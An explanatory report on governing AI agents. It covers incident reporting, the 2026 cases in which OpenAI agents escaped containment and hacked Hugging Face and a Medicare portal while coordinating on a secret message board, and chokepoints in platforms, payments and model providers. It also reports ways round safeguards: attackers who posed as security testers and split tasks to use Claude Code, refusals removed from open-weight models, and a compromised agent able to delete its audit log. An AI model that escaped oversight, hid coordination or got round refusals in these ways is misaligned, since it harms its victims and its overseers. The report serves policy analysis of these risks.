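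Incident reporting starts when somebody who causes, suffers or witnesses an event that could result in harm reports it. Chan and colleagues also propose giving agents tools to file reports, because agents may detect problems that no deployer can. If one agent sends malicious instructions to another, the first agent's deployer may never find out what happened to the second. Reports from people and agents that interact with a locally run agent matter even more, because no deployer monitors it.

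A reporting system has to filter out false and unhelpful reports, analyse the rest and respond to them. Attackers could use agents to write thousands of convincing false reports and distract investigators from a real incident. Requiring people to prove their identity would reduce the number of false reports, but might discourage whistleblowers. Even an honest and detailed report may not be enough to identify an anonymous agent.

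Companies may hesitate to report incidents that damage their reputation. Confidential reporting, which is common in aviation, helps an industry learn from failures but does less to hold anyone accountable. Chan and colleagues think accountability will probably require government intervention. When they wrote, several civil-society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but governments and companies had made no commitment to act on them. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority.

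### Two incidents and their delays

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show where reporting can fail. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, reconstructs the dates of the attack on Hugging Face from an interview with a Hugging Face co-founder and from unnamed sources. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the other incident, in Australia, using emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

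| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | About 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI and the affected organisation made contact | About 20 July | Email sent 10 September, seen 11 September |
| Public learned of the incident | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September |

Australia received the notice on 10 September local time, 83 days after the access. Some accounts, including Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, use the US date of the access, 18 June, which gives 84 days.

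Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but did not know whose agents were responsible. It could have used a verifiable agent ID to find out whom to contact during the attack, provided the ID remained attached after the agents escaped containment.

A shared reporting system would have been more dependable because it would not have relied on the agents to identify themselves. Hugging Face could have reported the time and nature of the attack by 13 July, and the system could have sent AI companies a request to check their records for that period. This might have revealed the source up to a week sooner.

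It would not have prevented the attack, which would have required an oversight layer that alerted OpenAI's staff while the agents were still running. Sources told Satter and colleagues that the first escape attempt came around 9 July, two days before the intrusion began. Fortune (2026) also treats real-time or near-real-time monitoring as critical to preventing another such breach.

Reports from agents might also have helped. According to Fortune, the agents coordinated the attack on a secret message board, so an agent with access to it could have alerted staff. But nobody can rely on an agent to report an attack it is taking part in.

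In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the access at the time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the access, following a review of billions of past agent runs. An agent ID would have made little difference, since Services Australia did not know there was anything to trace. Better monitoring at either organisation could have shortened the delay. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian investigation was also to examine why government systems had missed the access. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in an unauthorised way, according to *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*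 (Xinhua, 2026).

OpenAI then took another 29 days to inform Services Australia. A legal deadline could have shortened this delay. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article on agents that hijacked a German wiki. If Australia had had a similar rule, counted from 12 August, the 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than the actual one, and the two-day limit would have required it 27 days earlier.

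The European rule requires a report to the EU's AI Office, not a warning to the victim. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders could not check whether the company had met the deadline.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can discourage companies from looking, because a company that never reviews old agent runs will discover fewer incidents and have less to report. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia may offer some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, which would make looking less risky. The parliamentary inquiry proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. Reporting would then depend less on the companies' willingness to come forward,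 although the experts would need access to the relevant records.

In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation did not itself create a duty to report or set a start date. OpenAI had told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

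A reporting rule also has to specify where reports go. OpenAI emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident only nine days after the email, according to Information Age. A staffed reporting desk that forwarded serious cases to the right agencies could have removed most of that delay, but the much longer delay was the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

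## Control through platforms, payment networks and model providers

A company that supplies something an agent needs can refuse to deal with it before it acts, whereas an incident report comes afterward. To buy a pair of shoes, for example, an agent needs a model to work out what to do, a website that sells shoes and a way to pay. Each of these can be a chokepoint, a private service that many agents need and whose provider can therefore set conditions on them.

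In "Visibility into AI Agents" (2024), Chan and colleagues propose that tool providers help enforce the use of agent identifiers. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent without an identifier from a deployer it trusts, and the identifier could confirm that the agent has permission to make payments. Developers who want their agents to be useful would then adopt identifiers without a regulator having to inspect each agent. The bank would also benefit from being able to study how agents use its service and turn away abusive ones.

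Chan and colleagues meant this for agents that people run themselves and that no deployer controls. Website operators, payment companies and model providers now use the same power over commercial agents. Each sees a different part of an agent's work, so each can stop different actions.

| | What it sees | What it can require | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Requests to its own service and the customer's account | An identifier, a linked account, the customer's confirmation | The agent's visits, its purchases or the customer's account |
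| Bank or card network | The payee, amount and time, but usually not the items | Registration of the agent, proof of the customer's consent, spending limits | A payment, a card or every payment through one agent |
| Model provider | What goes into and comes out of its model | Compliance with its terms, identity checks, safeguards in the customer's product | An account, a whole company or access to newer models |

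### What websites require of agents

Walmart has come close to the conditional access that Chan and colleagues described. Sostav's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов*, citing Reuters, reports that Walmart gives an outside agent a profile linked to the customer's account and lets the customer confirm purchases and set spending limits. Gap and Coach are stricter. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that they let agents browse their catalogues but not complete a purchase.

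Websites still struggle to tell welcome agents from unwanted software. Walmart's checks that a visitor is human have blocked Muse, an agent from the technology company Meta. Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners, says it did not intend this, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. The property site Zillow has also acknowledged that its defences sometimes block agents it permits. A customer whose agent is blocked can't easily tell whether the site meant to block it.

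A single intermediary can also set the rule for many websites. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' sites, lets owners treat search crawlers, AI training bots and users' agents differently. Since 15 September, it has blocked agents by default on pages that display advertisements on new domains. Owners can change the setting, but many people leave defaults alone. Because the default depends on advertising, it probably does more to protect sites' income than to keep out dangerous agents.

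### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon has taken one of the strictest positions. Before the AI company Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Comet includes an agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

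Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering private accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

The first ruling depended on whether an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon. She found strong evidence that it entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended her order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

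Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges considered the customer to have "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product.

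Perplexity had support from outside the AI industry. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting it (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union separately urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

The ruling gives developers limited protection. It covers only two hacking laws and came at an early stage of the case, so Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of its terms of service. Cooley warns that a company could still be liable if its own servers contact the website or if it exercises more control over its agent. Developers therefore have a legal reason to send requests through the customer's computer, although doing so does not make the agent less likely to buy the wrong thing.

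On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's next attempt to stop the Assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December a federal judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

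Amazon can block an agent it recognises without a court order. In September it blocked Meta's Muse assistant after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it entirely. Amazon said Muse had stored customers' login details, and cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

This is a problem for the proposal by Chan and colleagues, who expected developers to adopt identifiers because they would give agents access to services. Amazon would have blocked Perplexity's agent if it had carried an identifier, so Perplexity had good reason to withhold one. Conditional access encourages honest identification only if agents that meet the conditions can use the service.

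### How an agent pays by card

Banks have begun to refuse agents that log in as the customer. JPMorgan Chase tries to block agents that move money by using shared passwords and reading the screen, methods its chief financial officer called "not secure". He also warned that customers who share their credentials could be responsible for what the agent does, according to Engadget.

Card networks are trying to give agents a safer way to pay. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, after developing it with Cloudflare. It works alongside a wider Visa programme that handles agents' access to cards. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120:

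1. Before any of this, the company behind the agent applies to Visa. If Visa approves the agent, it lists the agent's public key in a directory. The company keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The customer adds a card, confirms their identity and sets the $120 limit. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number for use by this agent, so the agent does not need the real one.
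3. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its request with the private key. The signature covers the shop's address, the page, the time and a number that the agent uses only once. It also states whether the agent is browsing or paying.
4. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature. If a thief copies the request and sends it again, the shop can reject it because it has expired or the shop has already seen its number. The thief can't send it to another shop because the signature names the first one.
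5. The agent can pass on details that help the shop recognise an existing customer.
6. At checkout the agent pays with the token. Visa and the customer's bank can compare the payment with the customer's limit and decline it if the shoes cost $150.

Visa exercises control by deciding which agents to approve. If an approved agent turns out to be fraudulent, Visa can remove its key from the directory, and every shop that relies on the directory will stop recognising it. The protocol is less effective at stopping unapproved agents, because shops can choose not to check signatures and such an agent may still be able to type an ordinary card number into a checkout page.

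A valid signature also does not mean that the agent bought the right product. Visa tested 22 models from 12 AI laboratories on shopping tasks, and the agents failed in about 43% of runs. NDTV Profit reports that in more than half of these failures the agent bought a product that did not meet the customer's requirements. More than one run in five therefore ended with a wrong purchase. Most of these purchases would probably pass the checks above, because the wrong product can cost the same as the right one, as with shoes in the wrong size.

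Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what a customer has authorized an agent to buy. A customer who is present signs a record of the items and the price before the agent pays, while one who is away signs the conditions for a purchase in advance. In a dispute, the bank can compare the purchase with what the customer signed, though this reflects what the customer approved only if the customer read it.

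Companies differ on who bears the loss when an agent's purchase goes wrong. American Express covers some charges that result from an agent's error, and the payment company Stripe protects certain purchases made through its Link wallet, but Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do. The same mistake could therefore cost a customer nothing or the full price, depending on the card and the shop.

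### Losing access to a model

Model providers see more of an agent's work than a shop or bank does. They can also influence many agents, since most agents rely on a few model families.

Model providers close accounts that people use for crime. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The attackers told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless. After detecting the activity in mid-September, Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. The response was much faster than a court case, but it came too late for the organisations already breached, and the group could have switched to another model.

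A model provider can also stop supplying a business customer. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX, the rocket and AI company run by Elon Musk, had bought two weeks earlier. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not give Cursor any new models before then.

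OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to doubt that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra.

These are reasons to distrust a customer, but the cutoff would have been a weak safety measure. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own accounts or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Separate accounts might have made individual misuse easier to trace, but the cutoff's clearest effect would have been to make a competitor's product less convenient.

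OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting access. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models, now including Astra, in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of models and their outputs. But Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that neither company has explained what these protections are. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SpaceX resolved OpenAI's concerns or OpenAI decided it wanted the business.

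Competition among model providers limited the damage to Cursor. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. A product that depends on one model would be harmed much more by losing access to it. *Access Revoked*, published in the newsletter AI Central, reports that Anthropic also restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

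### What private companies do well

Private companies can act quickly. Amazon decided on its own to block Muse, but its lawsuit against Perplexity took four months to produce an injunction, which the appeals court overturned five months later. A regulator would also need time to write rules and find violators.

Platforms, payment networks and model providers can control agents across borders. A card network can apply one rule to shops in many countries, whereas a national regulator usually has to ask for help abroad. A model provider can cut off an agent's access to its model without knowing where the agent's user lives.

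Payment companies also already run systems against fraud. They can verify a customer, compare a payment with past spending, freeze a card and reverse a charge. Banks bear part of the cost of card fraud, so they lose money if they let a bad agent through and lose fees if they refuse a good one. This makes them better suited to judging agents than a shop that may refuse an agent mainly because the agent ignores advertisements.

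### Rivals, users and appeals

A company can cut off an agent without giving its user a hearing. Perplexity could argue its case in court and appeal, and Cursor had a contract with about 11 weeks' notice, but someone whose agent fails at a checkout may get no explanation. Even a small rate of mistaken blocks would affect many people if agents became common. The mistakes at Walmart and Zillow happened even though neither company wanted to exclude those agents.

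Amazon may also be judging a competitor, since it has its own agentic service, Buy for Me, which purchases products from other brands' websites. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that Amazon could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms. This suggests that money is part of the dispute, but it does not prove that Amazon's security concerns are a pretext, because a contract could include security conditions.

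Jassy says outside agents have not yet significantly affected Amazon's advertising revenue. That may change. According to Sostav, Morgan Stanley forecasts that agents could make 10–20% of US online purchases by 2030. Amazon would also lose the data it uses to target advertisements if agents bypassed its pages.

Chan and colleagues also warned that their proposal for making agents accountable could leave users with less choice and privacy. If useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would feel strong pressure to use those deployers' agents, even if the agents kept excessive logs or worked badly in the user's language. Governments might demand the extra logging, or the deployers might influence the rules in their own favour. Relying on a few deployers would also make a shared fault more damaging.

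### Agents that answer to their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose "agent advocates", which users rather than platform companies would control and which would protect users' choices. They expect that if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce also run people's agents, those agents will increase surveillance and make it harder to switch to a competitor. They expect the same of agents run by companies trying to displace the incumbents.

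Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own. They also want open standards for safety and for connecting agents to services, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

Comet meets only part of this description. Perplexity defends its users' right to choose their own AI, and the Assistant does not belong to Amazon. But Perplexity's servers receive screenshots of what the user sees, and the company decides how the Assistant works, so a user free of Amazon's control can still depend on Perplexity.

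Full user control also has a drawback, because only the fraudster could stop an agent used for fraud. Banks and websites would then be among the few outsiders able to limit the harm, so user-controlled agents could make those chokepoints more important.

### Keeping access open

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the power their proposals would give tool providers. One is free certification, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. Let's Encrypt helped spread encryption across the web because small sites no longer had to pay or fill in forms. With open-source software and a similar certifier, people could add valid identifiers to their own agents without going through a large deployer.

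A certificate from Let's Encrypt shows that a visitor has reached the right web address, not that the site's owner is honest. A free certificate for AI agents would probably have the same limitation, so a bank would still need other checks. Services would also have to accept it. Web browsers treat Let's Encrypt certificates much like paid ones, but a free certificate for agents would be of little use if shops recognised only the agents in Visa's directory.

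Another remedy is to require identifiers only where the danger justifies it, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. An agent could then shop for groceries without certification but would need it to order a toxin. Rules could also cover businesses above a certain size and exempt personal use. These limits would protect most people's choice of agent, though a shop could still set its own conditions unless the law prevented it.

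Chan and colleagues would also consider admitting agents without identifiers and taking the missing identifier into account if they caused harm. A user who adopted the recommended measures would face less legal liability. US health data law is somewhat similar in that good practice can reduce fines, and the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy proposed similar protection for companies that follow best practice. This approach would give careful users a reason to comply without letting a platform exclude them. It would do little to deter a fraudster who does not expect to be caught, so banks would still need the power to refuse suspicious payments.

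## Agents built on open-weight models

Deployers can monitor the agents they run, and model providers can close a customer's account. Neither safeguard is available when a user downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can copy and run, and operates the agent alone. In their visibility paper, Chan and colleagues call this decentralised deployment and warn that people might choose it to avoid detection. A user could also build an agent from several companies' systems, none significant enough on its own for its deployer to watch closely.

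### Who can still act

How much control outsiders lose depends on where the model runs. The table compares an agent that a deployer hosts with one that the user runs with an open-weight model on rented or privately owned hardware.

| | Hosted agent | Open-weight model, rented hardware | Open-weight model, user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Deployer attaches an ID; tool providers can require one | User can attach an ID; tool providers can require one; compute provider may know the customer's name | User can attach an ID; tool providers can require one |
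| Monitoring | Deployer sees everything the agent reads and does; tool providers see their own part | User; tool providers see their own part; compute provider sees how much computing power the customer uses | User; tool providers see their own part |
| Records | Deployer and tool providers | User, who can delete them; tool providers; compute provider's account records | User, who can delete them; tool providers |
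| Shutdown | User, deployer or compute provider | User or compute provider; tool providers can block their own services | User; tool providers can block their own services |

If someone uses an agent on a home computer to cause trouble, the tool providers are left to respond, but each can protect only its own service. An internet provider could disconnect the machine, but only after someone traced the agent to it.

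Some companies, such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, serve open models to customers over the internet. An agent that uses one of these services is closer to the first column, because the customer has an account with the company, which may keep logs. Chocron and colleagues designed their tracing method to work with such companies too.

### Open-source software with a closed model

An open-source agent can still depend on a closed model. OpenClaw, a free agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. The user chooses which model it calls. OpenClaw's documentation page on Ollama, a program that runs models locally, lists set-ups with local models, cloud models or both.

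If the user picks Claude, Anthropic sees the model's inputs and outputs and can close the account, although the agent's memory and tools stay on the user's machine. No vendor sees any of this if the user picks a local model.

Anthropic used this power in early April 2026, when it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw. It did so because of cost, since agents use a model much more heavily than a person typing questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that subscribers could keep using Claude with OpenClaw if they bought extra usage or paid through an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), some faced bills up to 50 times higher. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of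 open-source developers.

About a week earlier, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) had explained how to switch an agent to an open model, either through a hosting service or on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Someone whose provider had cut them off for misuse could use the same instructions.

OpenClaw has some safety features, but the user decides whether to turn them on. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's containment environment is off by default and that a compromised agent could overwrite or delete the audit log. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of add-ons, relies on authors to declare the permissions their add-ons need, and no independent sandbox checks whether the add-ons keep to them. If the registry's operators screened add-ons before listing them, they would protect people who get add-ons there, even those who run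 everything at home.

### How far open models lag behind

Restrictions on closed models are much less effective once people can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at around three months.

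The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models for cyberattacks only. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

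In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap grew after July.

All of these estimates are rough. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version of an open model. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that Epoch AI's index tests models with simple standard tools instead of the software they are trained to work in, such as Claude Code. A complete agent could therefore lag by more or less than its model does. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, agrees on the ranking, judging that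 GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the leading American models.

People running models at home have to wait longer for frontier capabilities, because the best open models need more hardware than most people own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year. Controls on rented hardware could therefore delay some misuse by a few months more than controls on closed models alone, but they would not delay a criminal group that can afford its own servers.

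### Checks by compute providers

Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers look for large deployments of agents. A user with a vast number of agents can do far more harm than a user with one, and such a deployment uses enough computing power to be noticeable. At that scale, renting hardware also tends to be cheaper than buying it. If a provider could tell that a customer was running agents, it could ask for proof that the customer had adopted measures such as identifiers or activity logs.

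The compute provider would need to know who the customer was. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that the US government require providers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of such proposals, Heim and others later argued that providers should also keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce rules.

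Egan and Heim had the development of advanced AI in mind, which takes enormous computing power. Running an agent takes much less, and one that costs little to run can still be dangerous. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A provider looking for unusually large customers would not notice spending of that size. Someone with a bigger operation could divide it among several providers, each of which would see a modest account.

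Checking small customers as well would detect more of these agents but would be far more intrusive. Chan and colleagues say that because a handful of compute providers dominate the market, monitoring all their users would amount to monitoring much of society. Providers could infer sensitive information about customers, and attackers could steal it if a provider had poor security. The paper suggests exploring ways to avoid giving the provider sole custody of the logs, and being more open about what data providers collect and what governments request.

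*Beyond Training* cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models make control through compute providers partly obsolete because people no longer have to go through a few cloud companies. It also cites Gomes, who argues that restricting access to open-weight models only moves the risk elsewhere unless somebody governs the hardware too.

Hardware controls might eventually cover privately owned machines. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that the people affected by an agent decide how much computing it may use and issue a signed licence, with the limit enforced by the chip. The chip technology is at the prototype stage. The scheme is meant for agents with a definable community around them, such as one run by a municipality or a scientific consortium. A fraudster could avoid it by using one of the many existing chips that don't need a licence.

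### Conditions, identifiers and legal credit

Tool providers can set conditions for an agent regardless of where its model runs. However, an agent that breaks into a system does not need the owner to accept its credentials, and a scammer's agent can use services that don't require identifiers, such as ordinary email.

Open-source identifier software would help honest users meet these conditions, though Chan and colleagues expect it to need financial and technical support. They would start with voluntary standards, to learn where identifiers are useful before governments require them by law. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) describes a similar system, already implemented, that issues credentials through registrars and records why an agent appears in a directory.

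An agent's ID is less reliable evidence when the user runs the agent, because a user who holds the signing key can put the same ID on any number of agents or leave it off an agent that sends scam messages.

A similar weakness arises if courts give users credit for compliance when deciding liability, because the user holds much of the evidence. After an accident, a user could edit the agent's log to show that it had followed the recommended practices. The court would need a record that the user could not alter, or matching records from the tool providers.

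### Users who don't comply

A person who intends harm can avoid most of these measures. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes the same problem inside companies, where anyone who can call a model can create an agent without telling the security team. The paper argues that a control system that covers only known agents governs "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one".

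The paper's remedy includes discovery, or finding out which agents exist. A company can do this by searching its own network and accounts, but nobody can search every home computer. A government that tried would do more damage to privacy than most of the agents it found would.

Voluntary standards might not reveal deliberate misuse, as Chan and colleagues accept. Identifiers would still be useful for compliant users, whose agents also misread requests, overload websites and follow instructions hidden in emails. If an agent overloaded a website, its identifier would let the website's owner contact the user, who would probably want to stop the agent.

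Some criminals still use hosted models. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. They say criminals do this because hosted models are convenient and more capable. Both advantages will shrink if open models keep improving and become easier to run. Tracing and account closures, which work on hosted models today, may then catch fewer serious offenders.

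### The case for open weights

Advocates of open models see freedom from outside control as a benefit. Hugging Face's guide recommends local models because they offer privacy, full control and no usage fees. AISI, which studies the risks, agrees with much of this. An organisation can host an open model without sending data to the model's developer, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to the weights.

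The events of 2026 strengthened the argument for independence. One company's decision forced OpenClaw users to pay more or change models, and Cursor nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because of who had bought Cursor. Open models also put pressure on prices. At advertised rates, AISI's network test cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents and later defended openness, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

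AISI replies that the same openness prevents a developer from detecting misuse or improving safeguards after release, and that nobody can withdraw a released model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often remove that training easily. AISI's testers rarely needed to remove it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a cyber task, they got it to comply by asking again a few times. The Next Web, reporting on an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the organisation SaferAI, also concludes that open models are much further behind on safety than on capability.

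This is a strong reason for caution with models that can carry out cyberattacks, but a weak reason to oppose releasing a small model that sorts a family's email, which has the same privacy benefits and few of the dangers. A restriction in one country would also have limited effect, because both open models AISI tested came from Chinese companies and people elsewhere can download them.

### Safeguards before release, and defences after it

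Developers have to do most of their safety work before they publish the weights. AISI points to methods in training, safeguards, auditing and access. It says that combining several of them could meaningfully reduce the risk, although none guarantees safety.

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. A user who removes the model's refusals would then still have to teach it the missing material. But an agent with a search tool might find that material online. The method also suits some dangers better than others. Most users lose nothing if a model lacks details of how to make a pathogen, but a model that can find and fix security flaws needs much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

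Before release, an auditor can try to strip a model's safeguards and then test what it can do. This gives the developer a more realistic assessment than testing the model with its safeguards intact, and a chance to withhold the weights. The developer could first give vetted researchers access, which would meet part of the demand for research use, but not the demand for privacy or independence.

Once the weights are public, potential victims have to protect themselves. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The gap is four to seven months, which is short for a hospital or a local council with old software. The Firefox exploits show that attackers may need even less time when a fix becomes public before users receive it,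 so software makers would also have to shorten that delay.

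## Separate markets for trading between agents

Hospitals and software makers can protect only their own systems. Controlling the markets in which agents trade could limit the damage from agents more broadly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy sets the terms on which many agents buy, sell and bargain, rather than isolating one agent's computing as a containment environment does.

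In one example, two users' agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency. The agent that gave way can then spend the money on something its own user wants more.

### Accidental and designed markets

A sandbox economy can arise by accident, as people adopt agents and the agents start dealing with each other, or somebody can design one for a purpose. Sandbox economies also vary in permeability, which is how much the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other.

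*GHIssueMarket* (Fouad and Maia, 2024) describes a test market for coding agents that is almost sealed off from the human economy. Agents auction programming tasks to each other and pay with a practice version of Bitcoin on a private network, so nobody would lose money in a crash. Fouad and Maia planned experiments on whether competition would make software cheaper to fix, but reported no results. At the other extreme, agents that buy from ordinary shops with their users' cards take part in the human economy.

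Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes. No single company or government controls its permeability, which results from many people's choices, so reducing it would require coordination. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a deliberately open global market that anyone could join without permission, where agents would trade and hold their own cryptocurrency wallets. The agents' identities would be independent of any human operator, which would make it harder to find someone to hold responsible.

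The main argument for designing agent markets deliberately is that a crisis among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so a human supervisor may notice a problem only after the damage is done. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want guardrails in place before trading starts.

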